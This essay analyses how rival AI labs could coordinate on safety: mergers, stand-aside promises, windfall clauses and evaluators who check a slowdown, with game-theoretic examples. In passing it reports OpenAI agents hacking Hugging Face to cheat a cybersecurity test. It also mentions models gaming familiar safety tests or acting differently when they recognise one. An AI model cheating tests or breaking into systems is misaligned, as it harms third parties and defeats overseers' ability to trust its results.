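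By February 2026, members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update says this helped members make their models safer, but it doesn't say how often they shared anything or what they changed as a result. Felstead noted in November 2025 that very little was public about how the sharing works.

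The Frontier Model Forum treats these exchanges as separate from reporting accidents. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that combining them could produce a system too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. The concern is reasonable, but a distrustful lab would probably learn more from a rival's accidents than from its list of jailbreaks, because accidents show how well the rival's precautions work.

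The members also use the Forum to protect their lead. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards, so preventing copying can also protect the public. Rivals can cooperate against a third company much more easily than they can restrain each other.

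Outside the Forum, labs publish safety research that anyone can use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. None of these arrangements limits how fast a lab may use what it learns. They also leave out some of the labs that most need help. Musk's company, which failed the summer safety index, is not a member of the Forum, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies.

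Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body to set safety standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight but intend to go ahead without it, and hope to launch by early 2027.

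Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at self-regulation. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry ran a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. Without such a regulator, the labs' new body could spread safety methods quickly but would struggle to stop a member from using them to speed up its AI development.

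## Deciding whether to merge or stand aside

A lab that gives its rival safety methods cannot be sure that the rival will use them to become safer rather than to move faster. A merger removes that worry, because the giver and the receiver then work for the same company. A lab can also end the contest by standing aside, which means that it stops building frontier systems and may lend its staff and computing power to the other lab. Both options are harder for a distrustful lab to accept than a joint pause, because people it distrusts may end up running the only programme the two labs have left.

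### What a merger changes

A merger removes one competitor and puts two safety teams to work on one system. The merged lab no longer fears that its former rival will overtake it, so it can use more of its lead for testing. But every other lab is still racing, so a merger between the first and second labs does little for safety if the third is only weeks behind.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

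The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that they do so because staying out would not protect a firm from a disaster, which is also the reason in Tan's model.

An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. An industry's labs share two units of resources equally. A lab's chance of finishing first is proportional to what it spends on speed. A lab that spends a full unit on safety builds a completely safe system, and one that spends half a unit builds a system with a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Each lab gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if a rival wins safely, and −1 if there is a disaster.

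| Number of equal labs | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Value of finishing first | Value if a rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 27% | 64% | −0.27 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | −0.43 | −0.71 |

The critical size here is three. With four labs, each would prefer that nobody build AGI, but it loses 0.27 on average if it finishes first and 0.64 if it lets a rival finish first, so it keeps racing.

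If two of three equal labs merge, the new lab holds two-thirds of the pool. It can then spend a full unit on safety and still spend over four times as much on speed as the remaining lab. The risk falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from combining the safety work, since the risk would fall to 17 per cent even if everyone still spent a quarter of their resources on speed.

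Two separate labs could get the same initial benefit by sharing all their safety work, but each would then be tempted to move resources into speed. A merger removes that temptation between the two. The example also assumes that two safety teams can add their efforts, which is optimistic if they disagree about methods.

### When fewer labs do not help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. One reason for caution is that the effect of money on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have room to spend on both speed and safety, but above the critical size it makes disaster more likely. So if a merger reduced the field from six labs to five, both above the critical size, and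 the new company then attracted a lot of investment, the extra money could undo the merger's benefit. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk because each lab cuts the share of its computing power it devotes to capability research from 50 to 11 per cent. Going from five labs to four can make no difference, because every lab devotes 95 per cent to capability research in both cases, the most the model allows. Gan holds each lab's computing power fixed, so the remaining labs don't gain the computing power of a lab that disappears. These figures therefore fit a merger that shuts down one of the two research programmes better than one that combines them.

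In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, one of the three economists, models labs that each deploy their own system and choose how much to restrain it. A lab with a less restrained system wins more of the prize, but the least restrained system determines the risk for everyone. A single lab has no reason to take any risk. When there are two or more, they compete by loosening restraints, and this competition can be fiercest with just two.

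Let *π* be the value of winning divided by the harm from disaster. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that the pressure on *N* labs to loosen their restraints is proportional to

*π*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *π*)).

If disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, *π* is 0.1 and the pressure is about 11 per cent higher with two labs than with three, because a small advantage has more effect on who wins when there are fewer competitors. The pressure is equal when *π* is 1, and above that it is higher with three labs. So labs that fear disaster much more than they want to win could increase the pressure by merging from three to two.

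This result differs from the 2026 model's because the two papers describe different contests. In Polborn's model, restraint uses up no resources, so merging firms gain nothing from pooling safety work. In the 2026 model they do gain from it, and firms race to be first instead of competing with finished products. Real labs both race and compete with finished products, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The 11 per cent difference is small, though, compared with what two labs might gain by combining their safety work.

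Polborn's model also implies that it matters which labs merge, because the lab that most values winning determines how much restraint all the labs can sustain. If two careful labs merge, that lab is still there, and nobody becomes safer. The most useful merger would put the most reckless lab under a more careful one's control, but those two labs are also likely to have the most trouble agreeing.

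A merger that left only one serious developer would replace the danger of racing with the danger of concentrated power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that commercial competition helps to prevent this concentration. In an earlier blog post, quoted by Euronews (2026), Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have. A lab that distrusts its rival's aims would probably share this objection, even if it accepted that a single developer would be less likely to lose control of its system.

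### Who would control the merged lab

Even if a merger would clearly be safer than racing, the two labs have to decide whose safety practices the merged lab will follow. Each thinks its own are better, so each sees its own control as the safe outcome. They may fail to merge, although each would rather merge on the other's terms than race.

Suppose labs A and B care only about avoiding disaster, and both put the risk from racing at 50 per cent. Each thinks the merged lab would carry a 20 per cent risk under its own management and a 40 per cent risk under the other's. In the negotiations, each can insist on control or accept the other's. If both insist, the talks fail and they race. If both accept, they toss a coin for control. The table shows A's estimate of the chance of avoiding disaster, and B's estimates mirror A's.

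| | B accepts | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 70% | 60% |
| **A insists** | 80% | 50% |

A should accept if it is sure that B will insist, and insist if it is sure that B will accept. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one lab insists and the other accepts, but the game doesn't determine which lab does which. In a third equilibrium, each lab chooses at random and insists half the time, so the talks fail one time in four because both insist.

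Deeper distrust makes failure much more likely. Suppose each lab now puts the risk under the other's management at 48 per cent, still slightly below the risk from racing. A should then insist if it thinks B is more than 12.5 per cent likely to give way. In the equilibrium where neither knows what the other will do, each insists seven times out of eight, so the talks fail 77 per cent of the time.

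If each lab puts the risk under the other's management at 60 per cent, neither will agree to be managed by the other. Both would still prefer a coin toss to decide who manages over racing, since each would estimate the overall risk of the toss at 40 per cent. But the losing lab would then want to leave, and its researchers could easily do so.

Money is unlikely to settle the dispute. A company can compensate its rival's shareholders for giving up control, but no payment makes up for what the rival's leaders see as an extra 20 per cent chance of disaster.

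A double veto might work better. If the merged lab can train or release a model only when both former safety teams approve, it will do nothing that either A or B considers too dangerous. Each should then think the merged lab is at least roughly as safe as it would be under its own control. But the lab will move more slowly, because each decision has to wait for whichever team is more worried about it. That delay is acceptable if the next competitor is a year behind, but not if it is a month behind. A veto also doesn't settle what the lab should do with a system that works, so it does little to reassure a lab that distrusts the other's aims.

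OpenAI already has a related internal veto. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission as well as shareholders, and kept a non-profit above it. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, calls this power the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. It also points out that all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. In a merged lab, a veto would reassure the weaker side only if the people holding it did not also answer to the stronger side.

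### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

After OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, the remaining directors met Anthropic about merging the two companies. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was one of those directors, confirmed this in May 2026 while testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

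In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that under the proposal Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was unhappy about it, while the other directors were more supportive. In his recollection, the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that the board also approached Amodei about replacing Altman, and that Amodei declined both proposals.

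Most of OpenAI's directors were apparently willing to hand over control, so the two sides do not seem to have deadlocked over it. But the directors had little to hand over without the staff. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was soon back in charge. Most of a lab's value lies in people who can go elsewhere, so a merger needs their consent as well as the board's.

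A few days of talks during a crisis are weak evidence of how a carefully planned merger would go. But conditions have probably worsened since. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blames the deep split between the two companies for the race towards ever more powerful models. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, which gives it more owners to persuade, and a merger of the two leading labs would be subject to competition law.

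### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

A lab could avoid a deadlock over control by promising in advance to give way. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

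If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader could be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the second lab, with an enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.40. If the second lab stands aside and the third is 0.3 behind the leader, the leader's safety level rises to 0.60. If the third lab is at least 0.5 behind, the leader can be completely safe. The promise to assist also matters, because when a lab simply closes, its researchers may go to whichever rival pays most, including the one the lab trusts least.

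The clause's weakness is its condition that the rival be "value-aligned, safety-conscious". The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. A lab that distrusts every rival's aims or safety practices can conclude, even in good faith, that none qualifies, and so never have to stand aside, however far behind it falls. If two careful labs both adopted the clause but distrusted each other, they would race as before. The clause can restrain a lab that wants the profits for itself despite admiring the leader's safety work, but not one that races because it fears the leader.

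The condition also leads a lab to ask whether its rival is careful, when it should ask whether standing aside is safer than racing. Suppose B thinks the leader, A, would run a 40 per cent risk if left alone, while B would run a 20 per cent risk in A's place. Racing adds 20 percentage points to both risks, and A is twice as likely as B to win. The risk from racing is then two-thirds of 60 per cent plus one-third of 40 per cent, or about 53 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if B stands aside. Even if the two were equally likely to win, the risk from racing would be 50 per cent. B should therefore stand aside, although it considers A twice as dangerous as itself. Under the condition, however, B could easily decide that A was not "safety-conscious" and keep racing.

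#### Whether the promise still stands

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI, and the promise is not among them. Altman writes instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the promise in one way, since the other efforts need not be ahead or especially careful. But it only predicts collaboration and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

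On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's charter page still carried the promise to step aside. Euronews had therefore overstated the change two months earlier, when it reported the new principles under a heading which said that OpenAI would no longer do so. OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the promise there, because the new company agreed to publish the charter in its restructuring agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The agreement describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

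Sources disagree on how far this binds OpenAI. A summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the promise as still binding and notes that the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement. An analysis that Whitmer co-wrote for Not For Private Gain welcomes the charter's survival as an important concession, but says the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. The second reading seems right. An attorney general could object if OpenAI took the charter down, but would find it much harder to prove in court that a particular rival was value-aligned and that OpenAI should have stopped competing with it.

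### Sharing the winnings

Labs that cannot agree on who should run a merged company might still agree to share what the winner earns. Bova and colleagues also worked out when labs would want to sign their windfall clause, in which every lab pledges part of any enormous profits to good causes.

In one example, the leader has a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and each lab values donated money half as much as money it keeps. Without a clause, the leader's safety and expected payoff are both 0.40, and the trailing lab's payoff is 0.20. The model's formulas imply that the leader does best if the labs pledge three-quarters of the prize. The leader can then be completely safe, and after the donation its payoff rises to 0.625 and the trailing lab's to 0.50. Both gain because the race's 60 per cent risk of disaster was reducing their expected payoffs by more than the donation does.

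Labs can also sign the clause before they know who is ahead. With two labs, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2, both would gain by pledging the entire prize if donated money were worth at least about 60 per cent as much to them as money they kept. Bova and colleagues find that labs would rarely want to abandon such a pledge later. A leader might wish it had pledged less, but it would usually still prefer the clause to no clause.

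A lab that refused to sign could benefit from the others' caution without giving anything up. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects the signatories but lets a single lab block the arrangement.

If the trailing lab distrusts the leader's methods, the leader can lose by offering the clause. The following calculation adds this distrust to their model. If the trailing lab thinks the leader's precautions work only half as well as claimed, pledging three-quarters of the prize raises the leader's safety only from 0.27 to 0.33. The leader's payoff falls from 0.27 to 0.21 because the leader gives away much of the prize for little extra safety. In this example, a pledge of any size would reduce the leader's payoff. Labs should therefore settle doubts about each other's precautions before they negotiate over profits.

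Enforcement is also a problem, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to collect the money. Labs can also revise their promises well before that point. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns and reserve profits above the cap for its non-profit, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause with one signatory. The 2025 restructuring abolished the cap and instead gave the non-profit 26 per cent of the company, along with a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the non-profit a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

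### Building one model together

Labs could also combine their most advanced research and remain separate in everything else. The most detailed proposal of this kind, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), suggests merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one and giving the merged lab enough money, talent and computing power to stay ahead of everyone else. The merged lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power needed to run the models roughly equally, because a copy of the best model is of little use to a country that can barely run it.

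Their argument starts from the fact that a model is software, which its owner can copy at almost no cost. A leader could therefore end a race at once by giving its model to the other side. But a promise to share is hard to believe, because either side could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If both sides use the joint lab's model and that model is the best available, neither has to rely on the other's honesty about what it has built.

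Two companies could copy much of this by sharing a base model, adapting it separately, and competing on products and customers. In Gan's model, labs under ideal openness slow down because every discovery reaches all of them at once. The two companies would have a private version of that openness, but it would slow them only if outsiders were too far behind to threaten them. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint lab to monitor for danger more responsibly than two racing labs. They also count the faster exchange of ideas as an advantage, but it could be a drawback for a company that thinks safety research is already behind.

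A joint lab would settle only part of the control problem. Each company could adjust the finished model to its own standards, but the most dangerous decisions may come earlier, when the lab decides how large a model to train, how to test it and whether to continue after a worrying result. The companies would have to agree on one set of rules for those decisions, perhaps one that gives each a veto. They would also have to commit most of their best researchers and chips. Otherwise either could train a better model on its own, and the other would again have to guess what its rival was doing in secret.

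## Making a slowdown visible to the rival

A lab mostly judges its rival's progress by the models the rival releases, which can be months behind the ones the rival's staff use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November, at least three months after the oldest was finished. A lab could use a gap like this to cheat on a slowdown by releasing models at the agreed pace while developing them faster in private.

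From outside, a lab that is only delaying releases can look the same as one that has slowed development. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos models, someone who saw only its public products could not have told whether it was building more slowly or just releasing later. So a lab that holds back a model to protect the public also makes its speed harder for a rival to check, unless it tells the rival about the model.

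### How long the rival can go without knowing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which a lab's internal progress becomes public only after a fixed lag, *L*. Labs A and B start level and advance at speed *g*, keeping pace with the safety threshold. Each plans to race forever once it sees that the other has sped up. If B secretly races at the top speed of 1, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before A finds out. A then races at the same speed, so it never catches up, and B keeps its extra profits until a disaster occurs.

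The following calculation applies the paper's formula to the earlier worked case, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each lab and an open race is worth 0.345. If B cheats, its future is worth

*V*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term covers the time before A finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. The value of cheating rises from 0.345 if A finds out at once to 0.417 if A never does. It equals the value of pacing, 0.400, when *L* is about 0.61, which gives B a lead of about 0.30 by the time A finds out. With any longer lag, B does better by cheating, so the two labs cannot sustain pacing.

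At the earlier discount rate of 30 per cent a year, one unit of time is ten years. The longest tolerable lag is therefore about six years, and the lead is worth three years of full-speed work. This answer depends heavily on the hazard, so there may be less leeway than it suggests.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Lead a cheat gains in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | None | – |
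| 0.06 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 0.07 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.08 | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.09 | 6.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any | – |

The lag doesn't matter at the low-hazard end of the table, because each lab would rather race even if its rival could see everything. It doesn't matter at the high-hazard end either, because each lab is willing to pace whatever the other does, so neither needs the threat of a race to keep it pacing. At intermediate hazard levels, faster news always makes pacing easier to sustain, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, where it can undermine an agreement to stop on a common date. But even instant news doesn't guarantee pacing, because both labs racing is also an equilibrium in this range.

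Fiercer competition shortens the tolerable lag. Suppose labs still discount at 30 per cent a year, but a lab's own full-speed progress adds 100 per cent a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 80 per cent a year. If the hazard is 0.15 a year and *g* is still 0.5, pacing can last only if the lag is under about seven months.

In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Neither assumption fits the labs of 2026. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hidden systems also help build their successors, so a secret lead may grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*.

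### What the rival would need to see

Lab B can look at four main things to judge whether Lab A has slowed down and is using the time well.

| Evidence | Who could check it | How A could fake it or B could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | An evaluator with A's computing records, or A's cloud supplier | A could split a large run into smaller ones, or speed up without using more computing power |
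| Internal capability | An evaluator who can test unreleased models | A could withhold its best model, and the estimates have wide margins of error |
| Staff and computing power put to safety | An evaluator with staffing and usage records who can interview staff privately | A could relabel capability work as safety work, and spending does not prove results |
| Safety test results | B itself for released models, an evaluator for the rest | A could train a model to pass familiar tests, and a good score may only mean that the tests were weak |

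Misreading this evidence as a sign of cheating can do as much harm as missing a cheat. Suppose a false alarm comes once every ten years on average and both labs respond by racing forever. In the worked case, this lowers the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.384 and cuts the longest tolerable lag from 6.1 years to 4.4. B therefore needs evidence that arrives quickly and rarely makes an honest rival look like a cheat.

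### Measuring Anthropic's speed from inside

The most thorough outside check of a lab's speed so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data on training, staffing and the capabilities of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

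METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the recent acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. A rival that tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have missed the acceleration. Limits on computing power may still be useful, but they are a poor way to check that a lab is keeping to a given pace.

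Measuring capability directly works better, though not precisely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Measurements like these can probably detect a doubling of speed but not a modest slowdown. A six-week delay, for example, would lose a lab about 12 per cent of a year's progress, which is less than the margin of error. An evaluator could confirm the delay far more easily by checking when the training run started.

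Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's overall pace had only about doubled. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing problems with the sample size and the framing of the questions.

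METR's assessment was also slow to arrive. Anthropic's pace began to rise after October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. A lag of about a year would be slightly too long to sustain pacing at the table's hazard of 0.06, and well over the limit in the seven-month example. Anthropic had no pacing agreement to break, and its own reports gave earlier hints of the acceleration. But if two labs had relied on a one-off study like this to police an agreement, a lab that cheated would have had plenty of time to build a lead.

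### When the rival cannot see the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to exclude information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include the labs that would most need to check whether Anthropic had slowed down.

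Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could show others how to go faster. This is a good reason to hide research methods, but it gives a rival no reason to believe the conclusions.

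A trusted intermediary can partly solve this problem. OpenAI only needs to know whether Anthropic is moving faster than it promised, and an evaluator could tell it that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models or anything else that would help OpenAI speed up. OpenAI would then have to trust the evaluator instead of Anthropic, which may be much easier, especially if the same evaluator works inside both companies. There is some precedent for this. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

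The evaluator must be independent of the lab it evaluates. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

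The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but a rival reading only the public version could easily have thought Anthropic was moving much more slowly than it was. A lab that wants others to believe in its slowdown should therefore let someone check its public statements against its private ones.

### Evaluators who stay in the building

An evaluator who works inside a lab could notice a change of speed much sooner than a team visiting for a single study. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests the same remedy, because reporting on internal progress before release shortens the delay in noticing a change.

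Anthropic announced the first detailed terms in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing what they cover. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the November assessment.

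Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. A rival should give their reports less weight, because it can't tell whether a missing report means that nothing is wrong or that Anthropic refused permission. Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Faculty may do honest work, but these ties would give OpenAI an obvious reason to doubt a favourable report.

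Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the six evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with documents and will inevitably miss things. He is probably right about a full audit of a lab's safety, but checking whether a lab has started a large training run is a much smaller job, provided the evaluators can see all its computing records.

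Mutual pacing requires evaluators in both labs. If only Anthropic has them, OpenAI can see when Anthropic speeds up, but Anthropic has to guess whether OpenAI is doing the same. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, and Anthropic will have less reason to believe a reassuring report.

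### Labs testing each other's models

A lab can also let its rival test its models for problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following higher-priority instructions over conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

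Neither lab had a commercial reason to praise the other, so a favourable result from a rival is better evidence than one from the model's own developer. Testing like this could correct exaggerated distrust of a rival's methods, or it could show that the distrust is justified. In the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, exaggerated distrust makes even a careful leader less safe.

The two companies later discussed making the arrangement formal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. Rai's report of 22 September treats the talks as ongoing, but the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places them in the recent past. The deal seems to have failed. Ehsan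 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's summary of the reporting, which said the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles to labs testing each other's models. One is that a tester could use its access to distill the model. This may have worried the companies, though the deal covered only models they already sold to the public. The other is legal liability. If A warns B about a dangerous flaw and B releases the model anyway, A's warning becomes evidence against B in court. Ehsan thinks this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a lab can avoid the risk by staying out. But because ignoring a warning is legally risky, a lab that agrees to be tested gives its rival a reason to think that it will act on the warnings.

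Even if the deal had gone through, it would not have revealed a secret acceleration, because it covered commercial models and not what each lab was building internally. Cross-testing and embedded evaluators therefore serve different purposes, and labs that want to coordinate their pace probably need both.

### Why safety is harder to show than speed

Even if an evaluator convinces A that B has slowed down, A may still think B's methods are dangerous. Whether that matters depends on the agreement. In the August 2026 essay's game, the confidence A needed in B's pause rose only from 44 to 62 per cent when A thought B was twice as dangerous as itself. Good evidence of a pause could take A past either figure, so the labs could pause together without settling their disagreement about safety.

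Pacing is more demanding, because both labs keep building. In the earlier example, where A thinks B's poor precautions would add a hazard of 0.4 once B caught up, A would race even with proof that B had slowed down. To change course, A would need evidence about B's methods that brought its estimate of the extra hazard below about 0.32.

Evidence of safety is hard to produce. An evaluator can count chips and date training runs, but showing that a model is safe requires predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried yet. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently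 when it recognises a test.

Labs therefore supplement tests with written arguments for why a system is safe, which outsiders can examine. An early attempt, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Reviewers can find weak arguments, but they start from what the lab chooses to share, so their reviews are less useful against a lab that sets out to deceive.

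Outside reviews can also assess a developer's conclusion separately from its argument. METR's May 2026 review found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judged that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A distrustful rival could accept the first judgement and still worry about the second, because low risk from the July models is little evidence that the next ones will be safe.

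## Writing a commitment that depends on the rival

A lab that can check what its rival is doing can make promises that depend on what it finds. Under both "we will stop if you stop" and "we will stop unless you continue", the lab stops if it knows its rival has stopped and continues if it knows its rival is continuing. When it can't tell, the first promise lets it continue until it has evidence that the rival has stopped, while the second requires it to stop until it has evidence that the rival is continuing.

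| Commitment | What the lab does without evidence | Main weakness against a distrusted rival |
|---|---|---|
| "We will stop" | Stops | The rival can overtake without setting off a race |
| "We will stop if you stop" | Continues | Each lab may wait for the other to go first |
| "We will stop unless you continue" | Stops | The rival can race in secret, and a false alarm ends the pause |
| A rule that a government enforces | Stops, if it fears the penalty | The rival may evade inspectors or be in another country |

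Good evidence about what a rival is doing makes a conditional promise to pause much easier to accept than an unconditional one. In the August 2026 essay's game, a lab A that thought lab B was twice as dangerous as itself had to be 62 per cent sure that B would pause before it would pause too. Suppose instead that A can check on B first and pauses only if B seems to have paused. If B is pausing and A recognises this, A gains 1, because joint pausing is worth 0 to A and racing alone is worth −1. If B is racing and the check misses it, A loses 1.6, getting −4.2 instead of −2.6.

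| A's evidence about B | Confidence A needs that B will pause |
|---|---|
| None, so A pauses unconditionally | 62% |
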